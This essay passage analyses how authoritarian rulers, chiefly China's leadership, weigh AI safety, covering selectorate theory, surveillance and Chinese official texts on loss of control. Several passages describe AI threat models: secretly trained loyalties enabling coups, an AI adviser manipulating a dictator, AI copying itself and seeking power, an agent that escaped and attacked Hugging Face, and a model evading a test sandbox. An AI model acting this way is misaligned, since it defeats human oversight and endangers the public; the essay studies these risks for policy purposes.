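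The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also matters. When a small coalition is drawn from a large selectorate, a member who defects to a challenger may well be left out of the challenger's coalition, because many other people could take the place. Members therefore stay loyal for smaller rewards, and the ruler tends to last longer.

A rule that makes an AI catastrophe less likely is a public good. It protects the ruler's friends, the ruler's enemies and foreigners, and a general or party secretary gains nothing from it that a farmer doesn't. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that a ruler with a small coalition will supply too little AI safety. The same ruler has strong reasons to guard against personal threats, for example by paying well for a loyal bodyguard.

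Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the theory's statistical support disappears once researchers control properly for democracy, and the original authors replied with new tests.

China's Covid lockdowns are also an awkward case, because they are hard to describe as a favour to a small coalition. Until December 2022 the government accepted enormous economic costs to stop a disease from spreading through the whole population. Perhaps it did so because Xi Jinping had tied the leadership's reputation to the policy. If so, an autocrat may provide a public good when failing to do so would be personally humiliating.

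### Dangers that would move a ruler to act

Most autocrats who fall are removed by people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about one in nine.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could make coups easier. People who seize power have always needed many helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and planners, plotters would need far fewer people.

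Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. The head of an institution could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it was time to act on it. Or a small group could have sole access to capabilities that help in a coup, such as cyberattack or military planning. They worry mainly about democracies, but the argument should interest an autocrat at least as much. Unlike an elected president, who can appeal to courts and voters after surviving a coup attempt, an autocrat has little to rely on except the loyalty of the people who might be plotting.

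A ruler who took this danger seriously would want to test models for hidden loyalties, record who uses the strongest ones, and stop any single general or company from controlling them. Some of this is AI safety work, because a method that can find a loyalty an engineer planted in a model may also help find an aim the model acquired by accident.

The ruler would probably claim an exemption from these rules, though. Soldiers who can refuse to join a coup can also refuse to shoot at demonstrators. An army of machines that obeyed only the ruler would not join a coup and would shoot when ordered. The fear of coups is therefore a reason for the ruler to control everyone else's AI, and it may also be a reason to build more AI that obeys only the ruler.

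Other dangers lead to different rules:

- **Hostile propaganda.** Opponents or foreign governments could use AI to write persuasive attacks on the regime in large quantities. The obvious response is to control what chatbots and their users say, which does little to prevent severe harm.
- **Cyberattack.** An attack on banks or the electricity grid would hurt the coalition's businesses and embarrass the government. The ruler and the safety researcher want much the same things here, including tests of what models can do and better protection for important networks.
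- **Dependence on foreign models.** Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes shows that a supplier may set limits on its customer. An autocrat who depended on a foreign company would have even less influence over it. This fear encourages investment in sovereign AI, and a country can build its own AI without making it safe.
- **AI that obeys no one.** Loss of control would take power away from the ruler along with everyone else. Only this danger leads directly to the rules that safety researchers most want, such as proof that people can shut a system down.

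The last of these fears is the least familiar, since no ruler has yet lost power to a machine. Autocrats have long experience of coups, foreign propaganda and unreliable suppliers, and they have ministries to deal with them.

### Reasons to hold back

Economic growth is the most ordinary reason not to restrict AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe control and growth as competing aims that have shaped Chinese policy since the top leadership began paying close attention to AI in 2017. The balance between them shifts in cycles, depending on how China sees its technological capabilities and economic position. If that is right, Chinese leaders could welcome a safety proposal in one year and resist the same proposal in another, even if the danger had not changed. Growth also pays for the private goods that keep a ruler's coalition loyal, so a slowdown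 would threaten the ruler directly.

A ruler who slows domestic AI while a rival continues risks falling behind militarily, and defeat in war can end a regime. Elected leaders in Washington make much the same argument, but an autocrat can act on it without a legislature or a free press to object.

The third reason is that AI helps rulers watch their people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether police in China buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, whether it works, and whether the purchases help the AI industry.

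They took 9,267 events that indicated unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that compiles news reports from around the world. The events included protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. They combined these with 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and companies that make facial-recognition AI, which they identified among nearly three million government contracts in a finance ministry database. They also collected the software registrations of 7,837 such companies.

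Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies. This pattern alone does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force.

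To deal with this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people take to the streets on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it should have no direct effect on what the police buy three months later. When they counted only this predicted unrest, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The researchers also used the weather to test whether the technology worked. They measured how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it, because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison between places with more and less of it. An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's earlier police purchases of AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. AI bought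 by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. The evidence that police AI reduced unrest is less certain than the result about purchases, because it was significant only at the 10% level in the simplest analysis, though it was stronger after the researchers adjusted for population.

The companies benefited too. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the new products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler who restricted this technology would lose a means of control and might also slow a successful industry.

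The police also hired fewer people after buying facial recognition technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. That could matter to a ruler who worries that officers might disobey orders, because the technology does some of their work.

Beraja and colleagues infer the political motive from the timing of the contracts. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly because of repression. Their data cover facial recognition, which differs greatly from frontier AI. A government could require shutdown tests for its largest models without removing any surveillance cameras. The surveillance motive therefore explains resistance to privacy rules better than it explains resistance to rules against loss of control.

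Rulers can also exempt their own police. *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* reports that China's newer rules on facial recognition still let security forces identify people without permission. The technology is useful to rulers elsewhere too. Police in Moscow have used the metro's face-payment system to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. The conflict with AI safety will sharpen if security services come to rely on frontier models, for instance to read millions of private messages, because a rule that delayed such a model would also delay its use by the police.

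### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these motives combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a ruler adopts a rule whenever

**cut in probability × ruler's own loss > cost of the rule**

The ruler's loss from a disaster is 100, which stands for losing power and perhaps being killed. The ruler's loss from each rule is 2, which stands for lost growth and annoyed supporters. A rule is therefore worth adopting only if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than 2 percentage points.

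The first rule makes chatbots refuse to help people organise protests. It reduces the risk of regime-threatening unrest by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 to the ruler. Since 5 is more than 2, the ruler adopts it.

The second rule makes developers prove that they can shut down their most powerful models. If only the ruler's country adopts it, the risk of a global loss of control falls by just half a point, because another country's AI could still cause one. The ruler values that reduction at 0.5 and rejects the rule. If rival countries adopt the same rule, the risk falls by 3 points, which the ruler values at 3, so the ruler adopts it.

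An elected leader can make the same calculation. That leader might lose the next election because of unrest, but a defeated prime minister normally keeps a house, a pension and personal freedom, so suppose the loss from unrest is 20 instead of 100. A global loss of control over AI could kill elected leaders as easily as dictators, so that loss stays at 100.

| Rule | Cut in risk | Worth to the autocrat | Worth to the elected leader |
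|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots refuse to help protesters | 5 points | 5: adopts | 1: rejects |
| Shutdown tests in one country | 0.5 points | 0.5: rejects | 0.5: rejects |
| Shutdown tests in rival countries too | 3 points | 3: adopts | 3: adopts |

With these numbers, the two leaders disagree about protest and agree about loss of control. Elections can still affect the decision by changing the cost. If many voters fear AI, an elected leader gains support by restricting it. If this support is worth 1.6, the shutdown tests cost 0.4 instead of 2, and the leader adopts them even if no other country does. Selectorate theory would predict this, since a large coalition rewards public goods. But if voters care more about cheap services and jobs, the cost goes up. It may also go up for an autocrat whose coalition includes the owner of the leading AI company. At a cost of 4, the autocrat would reject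 the shutdown tests even if rivals adopted them.

The 3 points count in full only if the rivals would refuse to act without this ruler. If the rivals will adopt shutdown tests anyway, the ruler's own tests may add only half a point, and it is tempting to leave the testing to them.

The model also treats each rule separately, though governments often put several into one law. A licensing law for AI might include both the protest rule and the shutdown tests. If the package still costs 2, the ruler gains 5.5 and adopts it. But almost all of that gain comes from the protest rule, so the ruler has the most reason to enforce that part.

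Time horizons are also missing. An autocrat who expects to rule for twenty years may take a danger that develops slowly more seriously than a president with two years left, but an autocrat who expects a coup within months will hardly think about it. Even after leaving office, a leader could still be killed by a catastrophe.

Bad information may matter more than any of this. Nobody can measure the probability of losing control of AI, and the ruler has to rely on other people's estimates. If subordinates hide bad news, the ruler may believe that a rule would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point when the engineers privately think it would cut it by three points. The ruler would then make a disastrous decision despite calculating correctly from the estimate he was given.

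Finally, the model assumes a single, selfish ruler. A committee may reach a different decision through bargaining, and some dictators care about their country or their grandchildren.

### Do autocrats have more to fear?

Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictatorships are more vulnerable than democracies to an AI takeover. In a democracy such as the United States, an AI system that learned to manipulate the president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it might need to manipulate only one person. Harari compares this to the case of Sejanus, who commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard and gained great power in Rome by controlling the information that reached Tiberius on Capri. An AI system that prepared a dictator's briefings could gain power in a similar way.

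The worked example gives this claim some support, because an autocrat has more to lose from a fall from power. Svolik's figures also support it, because they show that autocrats already have reason to fear the people around them. An AI adviser that runs around the clock and processes every report would add to that danger.

The best objection is that a real loss of control over AI would threaten every form of government. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies to autonomous AI. Even the most autocratic government cannot keep out polluted air or shield itself from a global market crash. States of both kinds are putting AI into their basic functions, and both could lose power to systems that the law cannot hold to account. Veitch is a legal scholar reasoning from theory, and no state has yet lost power to AI in this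 way. But it is hard to dispute that an AI system nobody can stop would threaten an elected leader even if it first escaped in a dictatorship.

Autocrats may even have an advantage in an emergency. They can cut the power to a data centre without waiting for a court, but this helps only if somebody dares to tell them in time that a model is out of control.

Harari and Veitch partly address different questions. Harari compares how easily an AI system could capture different forms of government, while Veitch asks whether any form of government protects people from the consequences. A dictatorship could be easier to capture, and the damage could still spread everywhere. On this reading, autocrats have more to fear than elected leaders from plotters who use AI and from AI advisers that mislead them, but about as much to fear from a global loss of control.

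A ruler who fears a general's AI won't necessarily become more cautious, and can respond by building a stronger AI. But the ruler would then depend on a machine that nobody knows how to make reliably loyal. A dictator can watch a general, promote a rival or hold the general's family hostage, but none of that works on an AI model. This may be the best argument for persuading a ruler who cares only about staying in power to take AI safety seriously.

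## How has China's leadership made AI risk a security matter?

In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, that AI had to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Officials have repeated the phrase ever since, but its meaning is ambiguous because the word for "safe", *anquan* (安全), also means "secure". DigiChina, a translation and research project at Stanford University, translated it as "secure" in 2018, and an editor's note in its *Forum: Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025) acknowledges that English translations of the term are rarely perfect.

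"Controllable" is just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology among the word's possible meanings. A leader who asks for safe and controllable AI may want AI systems that people can control, or chatbots that obey the party.

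China's official language on AI risk has become more specific since 2018, and it now includes the danger that people could lose control of AI. The country's binding rules have mostly dealt with other dangers.

### A doctrine with political security at its root

Xi announced the doctrine of "holistic national security" in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a party body that he chairs. The doctrine treats the people's security as its purpose, political security as its root and economic security as its foundation, and ranks military, cultural and social security after these. China's National Security Law of 2015 repeats this ranking, and its definition of national security lists the state's political power before territory and the people's welfare.

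In practice, political security means protecting the party's leadership and the system it runs. Buzan and colleagues allowed for a ruling party to replace the nation as the thing under threat, and Chinese law openly makes that substitution. A Chinese minister who calls criticism of the government a threat to national security can cite a statute, while a British minister would have to defend the claim.

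Advocates of AI safety could still appeal to the people's security, which the doctrine calls the purpose of national security. But the party holds that its own security never conflicts with the people's, because only the party can protect them. This makes it hard for anyone inside the system to argue that a measure protects the party at the people's expense.

The doctrine is also very broad, and official lists now name about twenty fields, including food, the deep sea, the polar regions and AI. With so many fields sharing the security label, it can't set any of them far apart from ordinary political issues. Persuading the Chinese government to call AI a security matter would therefore achieve less than persuading the British government to do so. AI does seem to have become more important within the list. An essay in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, called it a "key variable" affecting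 national security (*以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, 2026).

### From ChatGPT to the first loss-of-control scenario

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in China, though many people there found ways to use it. Zeng argued in 2025 that Beijing had reacted to ChatGPT as an ideological threat. A foreign model could tell millions of Chinese users things about Taiwan or the 1989 protests that no Chinese editor would print. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, proposed rules for generative AI. The final version took effect that August and requires chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

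While the CAC was still revising those rules, the Central National Security Commission met on 30 May 2023 and called for better security governance of online data and AI, and in the same passage for efforts to protect political security. This put AI on the public agenda of the party's highest security body, but the official summary of the meeting did not name any particular danger. The Center for AI Safety happened to publish its one-sentence warning about extinction the same day, but nothing in the summary suggests that the commission was thinking of anything similar.

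In October 2023, China warned of "unpredictable risks" in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* and asked every country to put equal emphasis on development and security.

The CAC first described loss of control in September 2024, in an AI Safety Governance Framework issued under its guidance. The framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Western safety researchers would recognise this scenario. But technical experts and policy advisers wrote the framework as guidance, and no minister had to act on it.

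### The warning reaches Xi

On 25 April 2025, Xi led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity. He called for faster lawmaking and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

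The specialists DigiChina invited to comment disagreed about how significant this was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, agreed that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, but noted that Xi had not specified any risk. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. The account did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and the professor who lectured to the Politburo worked on computer vision. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leaders probably saw falling behind the United States as the existential threat.

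Triolo's reading best fits the balance of Xinhua's account, in which one paragraph deals with risk and most of the others concern chips, software, data, talent and applications. If Triolo is right, China's leaders had already accepted an argument about AI and national survival, but one for building AI faster.

Other officials copied Xi's phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response, and it reappeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026 to set China's priorities for 2026 to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (Concordia AI, 2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The plan calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life and for strengthening security assessments and the registration of algorithms, but its only examples of risks are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It also calls for "exploring pathways towards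 AGI development" without saying what might go wrong with more general AI.

Technical officials had been more explicit. In September 2025 the CAC warned, in the second version of its framework, that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then begin to acquire resources and seek power. The new version also added a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, a later expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and change.

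In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase may mean little more than an agent deleting the wrong files, but the duty to intervene and block would also be useful against a more dangerous agent.

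Xi publicly addressed the risk of losing control of AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI must "always remain under human control", and that the faster the technology advanced, the more promptly measures against loss of control had to improve. Arcesati, in DigiChina's forum on the speech, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general. The speech is as official a statement as Burnham's, which came four months later, in November.

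It is less clear what Xi was worried about. Arcesati doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. But she saw a possible hint of it in Xi's distinction between "inherent" risks, which may include flaws in a model's design, and secondary ones. She also pointed to an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal, which seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

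Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, linked the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and concentrated on regulating applications. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China has to deal with the problem itself, and it also wants foreign governments to trust its products. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. The explanation implies that governments become more receptive to safety arguments as their own countries' AI improves, which would make it harder to persuade them before they have dangerous models.

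### Chen Yixin's six risks

Two months after Xi's speech to an international audience, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI for Chinese officials. Chen's ministry handles counter-intelligence and political security at home as well as spying abroad. His essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in the CAC's magazine, *China Internet and Information*, and Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) linked it to the Five-Year Plan's programme for modernising the national security system.

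Chen lists six risks, which the finance website 金融界 reprinted in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The table's last column shows whom or what he holds responsible.

| Risk, in Chen's order | What he describes | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread political rumours cheaply | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
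| 2. Cyberattack | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make it much easier to find and exploit software flaws | Some states and organisations |
| 3. Espionage and leaks | AI tools that gather secrets, and sensitive data that Chinese users enter into foreign AI products | Foreign spies, careless users and insecure software |
| 4. Technological monopoly | Export controls, blacklists and closed systems that keep advanced technology from other countries | "Certain countries" |
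| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information, and automated decisions for which nobody clearly answers | Faulty systems, people who misuse data, and laws that lag behind |
| 6. Warfare | AI that identifies targets and supports decisions, as in the American and Israeli war with Iran | Armed forces |

The order follows the doctrine, with political security first. Chen writes that AI-made rumours directly threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. He also stresses the scale of the problem, noting that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day.

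Chen does not mention loss of control in the six headings or the passages under them. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the official English summary of the essay, also covers his remedies and does not mention it either. The closest he comes is under espionage, where he warns about open-source agent tools such as the "lobster", which became hugely popular in China in the first half of 2026. He is concerned that outsiders could remotely take over a user's device, in which case the device would still be following a person's instructions.

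In discussing cyberattacks, Chen describes American models as weapons used by states and organisations. He does not mention the escaped OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July, although the incident would have helped a minister who wanted to show that American AI was dangerous.

Chen's omission of loss of control is not a denial of the risk. He opens the essay, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), by telling officials to study Xi's statements on AI closely, and Xi had called for measures against loss of control only two months before. The simpler explanation is that Chen wrote about the dangers his ministry exists to fight. It hunts spies and subversives, and a model that escapes its developers' control has no foreign culprit. Loss of control appears instead in the frameworks of the CAC, whose staff work with engineers and standards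 committees. Campaigners who take AI safety to China's security service because it is powerful may therefore be choosing officials with little professional interest in loss of control, the most important part of the case.

Most of the themes in Chen's September essay were familiar. He had warned of "AI-driven cognitive warfare" in an earlier article in the same magazine (Liu, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*). In September 2025 he had named foreign suppression of China's technology industry as the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). His April 2026 survey covered all threats to China, and Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists foreign-backed subversion first among them and the technology contest between great powers last. The new essay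 differs mainly in singling out particular American models, and Mythos seems to have alarmed Beijing as well as Washington.

To address these risks, China Daily reports, Chen wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also calls for more research into major issues such as AI development trends, and more work on AI's basic principles and key technologies, including chips and software. He wants faster legislation on AI research, development, application and oversight.

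Some of these remedies would help guard against loss of control, whatever Chen intended. A law that covers research and development could apply to a model still in training, unlike rules on public chatbots. If directed to, officials could also use the supervision platform to look for agents that exceed their instructions. The work on chips and software addresses the fear of foreign monopoly, but more computing power would let Chinese companies train stronger models, and none of the remedies would limit how capable those models could become.

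Chen also complains that other countries restrict technology in the name of national security. Xi made a similar point in July, when he urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI. These complaints are somewhat hypocritical, since China counts even the polar regions as a security field, but the two positions are compatible. Beijing objects when other governments use security to hold back China's development, while keeping a very broad definition for use at home.

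### Security as a condition of development

When Xi launched the doctrine in 2014, he said that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. Officials have applied this to AI ever since. Chen wants innovation to be the main driving force and security the baseline requirement. In July, Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), said that keeping AI safe and controllable did not mean shackling it.

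Tests that make agents dependable also help to sell them, because a bank will not let an agent handle its payments if it might empty the accounts. Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, made a similar argument in December, calling safety and controllability an important precondition for high-quality AI development (*加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, 2026). Zhang mentions loss of control and asks for special monitoring, audit records and human backup for high-risk systems. These measures add some cost but leave companies free to build larger models.

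The choice is harder when nobody yet knows how to make a model safe. The government must then wait or go ahead, and the doctrine doesn't clearly favor either. Waiting would reduce the risk of losing control, but it would also leave China more dependent on foreign technology and weaker in a war, both of which Chen lists as security risks. The doctrine therefore already contains a national security argument against safety rules, whereas opponents of regulation in Washington have to point to China to make one. People's Daily has warned against excessive restraint as well as a lack of regulation (*读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, 2026), and a state newspaper dismissed Anthropic's call to slow down as a Cold War tactic.

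The doctrine could nonetheless justify a halt. An AI system that might take decisions out of the leadership's hands would threaten political security, which the doctrine treats as the root of everything else, so no gain in growth could justify the risk. None of the official texts draws this conclusion. In the People's Daily piece, Gu Yekai came close to ruling it out, arguing that AI has no consciousness of its own, so whether it does good or harm depends on the people who use it, their methods and their goals. Gu also warned that AI, like a horse without reins, may run wild, but the argument attributes most of the danger to the people who use AI, which gives officials who accept it little reason to see AI itself as a rival for power.

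### From words to rules

China has clearly taken the first of the four steps of traction, since its top leader has publicly named the danger. Whether it has taken the second depends on which danger one means.

| Text | Mentions loss of control? | Binds AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | No | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 and 2025) | Yes | No |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (in force since January 2026) | No | Barely: its article on AI mostly sets tasks for the state |
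| 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | No | No: it directs officials |
| AI agent guidelines (May 2026) | Yes, as "operational loss of control" | Weakly: they are policy guidance, below a law or regulation |

Fear of ChatGPT led to binding rules within nine months. An official framework included loss of control in September 2024, and guidelines covered it within another twenty months. At a study session in April 2025, Xi asked for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. Six months later, legislators adopted an article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law that requires the state to strengthen both. The session probably influenced the article, though legislators may already have been planning it.

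This difference in speed suggests that political security came first, but China's decades of policing online content also explain part of it. The laws, staff and filters were already in place when chatbots arrived. China had nothing comparable for dangerous autonomy, and officials would struggle to write strict rules before the necessary tests exist. Hu Naying, an official at a state research institute, wrote in October 2026 that China's methods for evaluating models during development, testing highly autonomous abilities and monitoring systems after release still needed work (*AI越界警示*, 2026). Hu urged independent testing of highly autonomous models before release and warned against safety requirements that exist only on paper.

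China may legislate further on AI. A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, and Chen wants it to move faster still. In March, though, Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent and expected legislators to keep adding provisions to existing laws. Lu said in July that China imposes "modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose systems on which companies build their products. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

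China does enforce its rules on political content, and concern for political security has delayed the release of a model. Baidu, the search company, showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the government had approved it.

China's push for technological independence seems to have delayed another AI launch. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, and the launch slipped by months. The state seems to have accepted a setback for the sake of security, which is the fourth step, although the officials may not have expected the failures.

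None of the speeches, plans or essays described here mentions a model that the government delayed or cancelled because people might lose control of it. The government had at least one occasion to do so. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. In August, during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, K3 got around the sandbox meant to contain it. In his essay, published the following month, Chen named only American models as a cyber threat.

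Beijing may have stopped a project in secret, but any restrictions on open-source models would be publicly visible. Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in July, and Schaefer pointed out that free Chinese models give the country a rare chance to make others depend on its technology. Restricting them would give up something Beijing plainly wants. Media reports have suggested that China may place some limits on foreign access, but Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about unsafe models or about foreigners learning how the models work.

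## Does China's idea of AI security include the dangers safety researchers fear?

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety", which in English usually suggests an accident, and "security", which usually suggests an attacker. *Shengchan anquan* means preventing accidents in factories and mines, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity, and *zhengzhi anquan* is the political security that Chen Yixin put first in his essay on AI. An official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may be thinking of self-driving cars that crash, hackers who break into them, or chatbots that criticise the party.

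Chinese has a word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), which Xi used in Shanghai in July. But the vaguer word *anquan* is useful because people with different worries can use it to support the same policy. A scientist who fears that AI will escape human control and a censor who fears political rumours can both ask for more AI *anquan* without agreeing on which danger should take priority.

Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traced the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" to national security and sovereign control over technology. Specialists disagree about how much officials' views have changed since. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that China's understanding of safe AI still differs fundamentally from the one emerging in the West. An expert China Media Project interviewed in 2024 saw more change. In July of that year,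 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage about public security and public safety. The expert had not previously seen such a senior document use the term "AI safety" for anything other than content control.

### What appears near "safety" in official texts

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what governments mean by "AI safety" from the words that appear near the term. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*. For each set of texts, a program recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 terms.

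They then gave each pair of terms a score. A score of 0 means that the two share a window as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that neither ever appears without the other:

**score = log(actual shared windows ÷ expected shared windows) ÷ log(all windows ÷ actual shared windows)**

In the American texts, for example, the published scores imply about 2,010 windows. "Safety" appears in 280 of them and "robustness" in 15, so they would share about 2.1 windows by chance. They share 14, or 6.7 times as many. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 2.74 ÷ 7.17, or about 0.38.

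| Texts | Term most closely tied to safety | Score | Windows containing the term | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. In their account, the EU certifies AI as a product that must not injure anyone, the United States improves it as an engineering system that must not fail, and China manages it as a service that must not disturb social order.

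The numbers cannot support all of that. The window moves one term at a time, so a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15. The American result therefore seems to depend on one sentence. "Reliability", which came second, also appears in only 15 windows. The Chinese result is based on about nine mentions of stability, compared with 83 mentions of health in the European texts.

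Readers can't compare the scores across countries either. *Anquan* appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows, so even a word that always has it nearby gets a low score. The Chinese term for rights and interests, for example, always does and scores only 0.225. Stability scores 0.242 and health scores 0.517, even though stability is near *anquan* in 95% of its windows and health is near "safety" in 73%.

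Stability can mean that a service doesn't break down, as when China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to provide "safe, stable and continuous" services. A program that counts neighbouring words cannot separate this meaning from the political one, which is social order.

Some of the contrast also comes from choices Guo and Zhang made before counting. They had to treat safety and security as one term in Chinese but could separate them in English, so the Chinese texts were bound to appear to merge the two. They also exempted chosen words, such as "AI" and "safety", from a filter that removed weak links between terms. They call *anquan* a "super-node" that holds the Chinese network together, but it is linked to 29% of the other terms, the same share as "safety" in the European and American texts. They name only some of the texts they used, including the Biden order, which Trump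 revoked in January 2025, so their American findings may describe a policy that has ended.

The study's evidence is better on what Chinese officials regulate. The most influential terms in the Chinese network, which are mentioned dozens of times, concern generated content and the labels companies must attach to it. This is consistent with China's binding rules. But loss of control is not among the leading terms for any of the three governments, so the study provides little evidence of whether Chinese officials worry about it. The Cyberspace Administration's frameworks, which describe AI that seeks power, are better evidence that at least some officials recognise the danger.

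### The advocates and what they have achieved

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Their most visible success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, though its Chinese name reverses the English order and puts development before safety.

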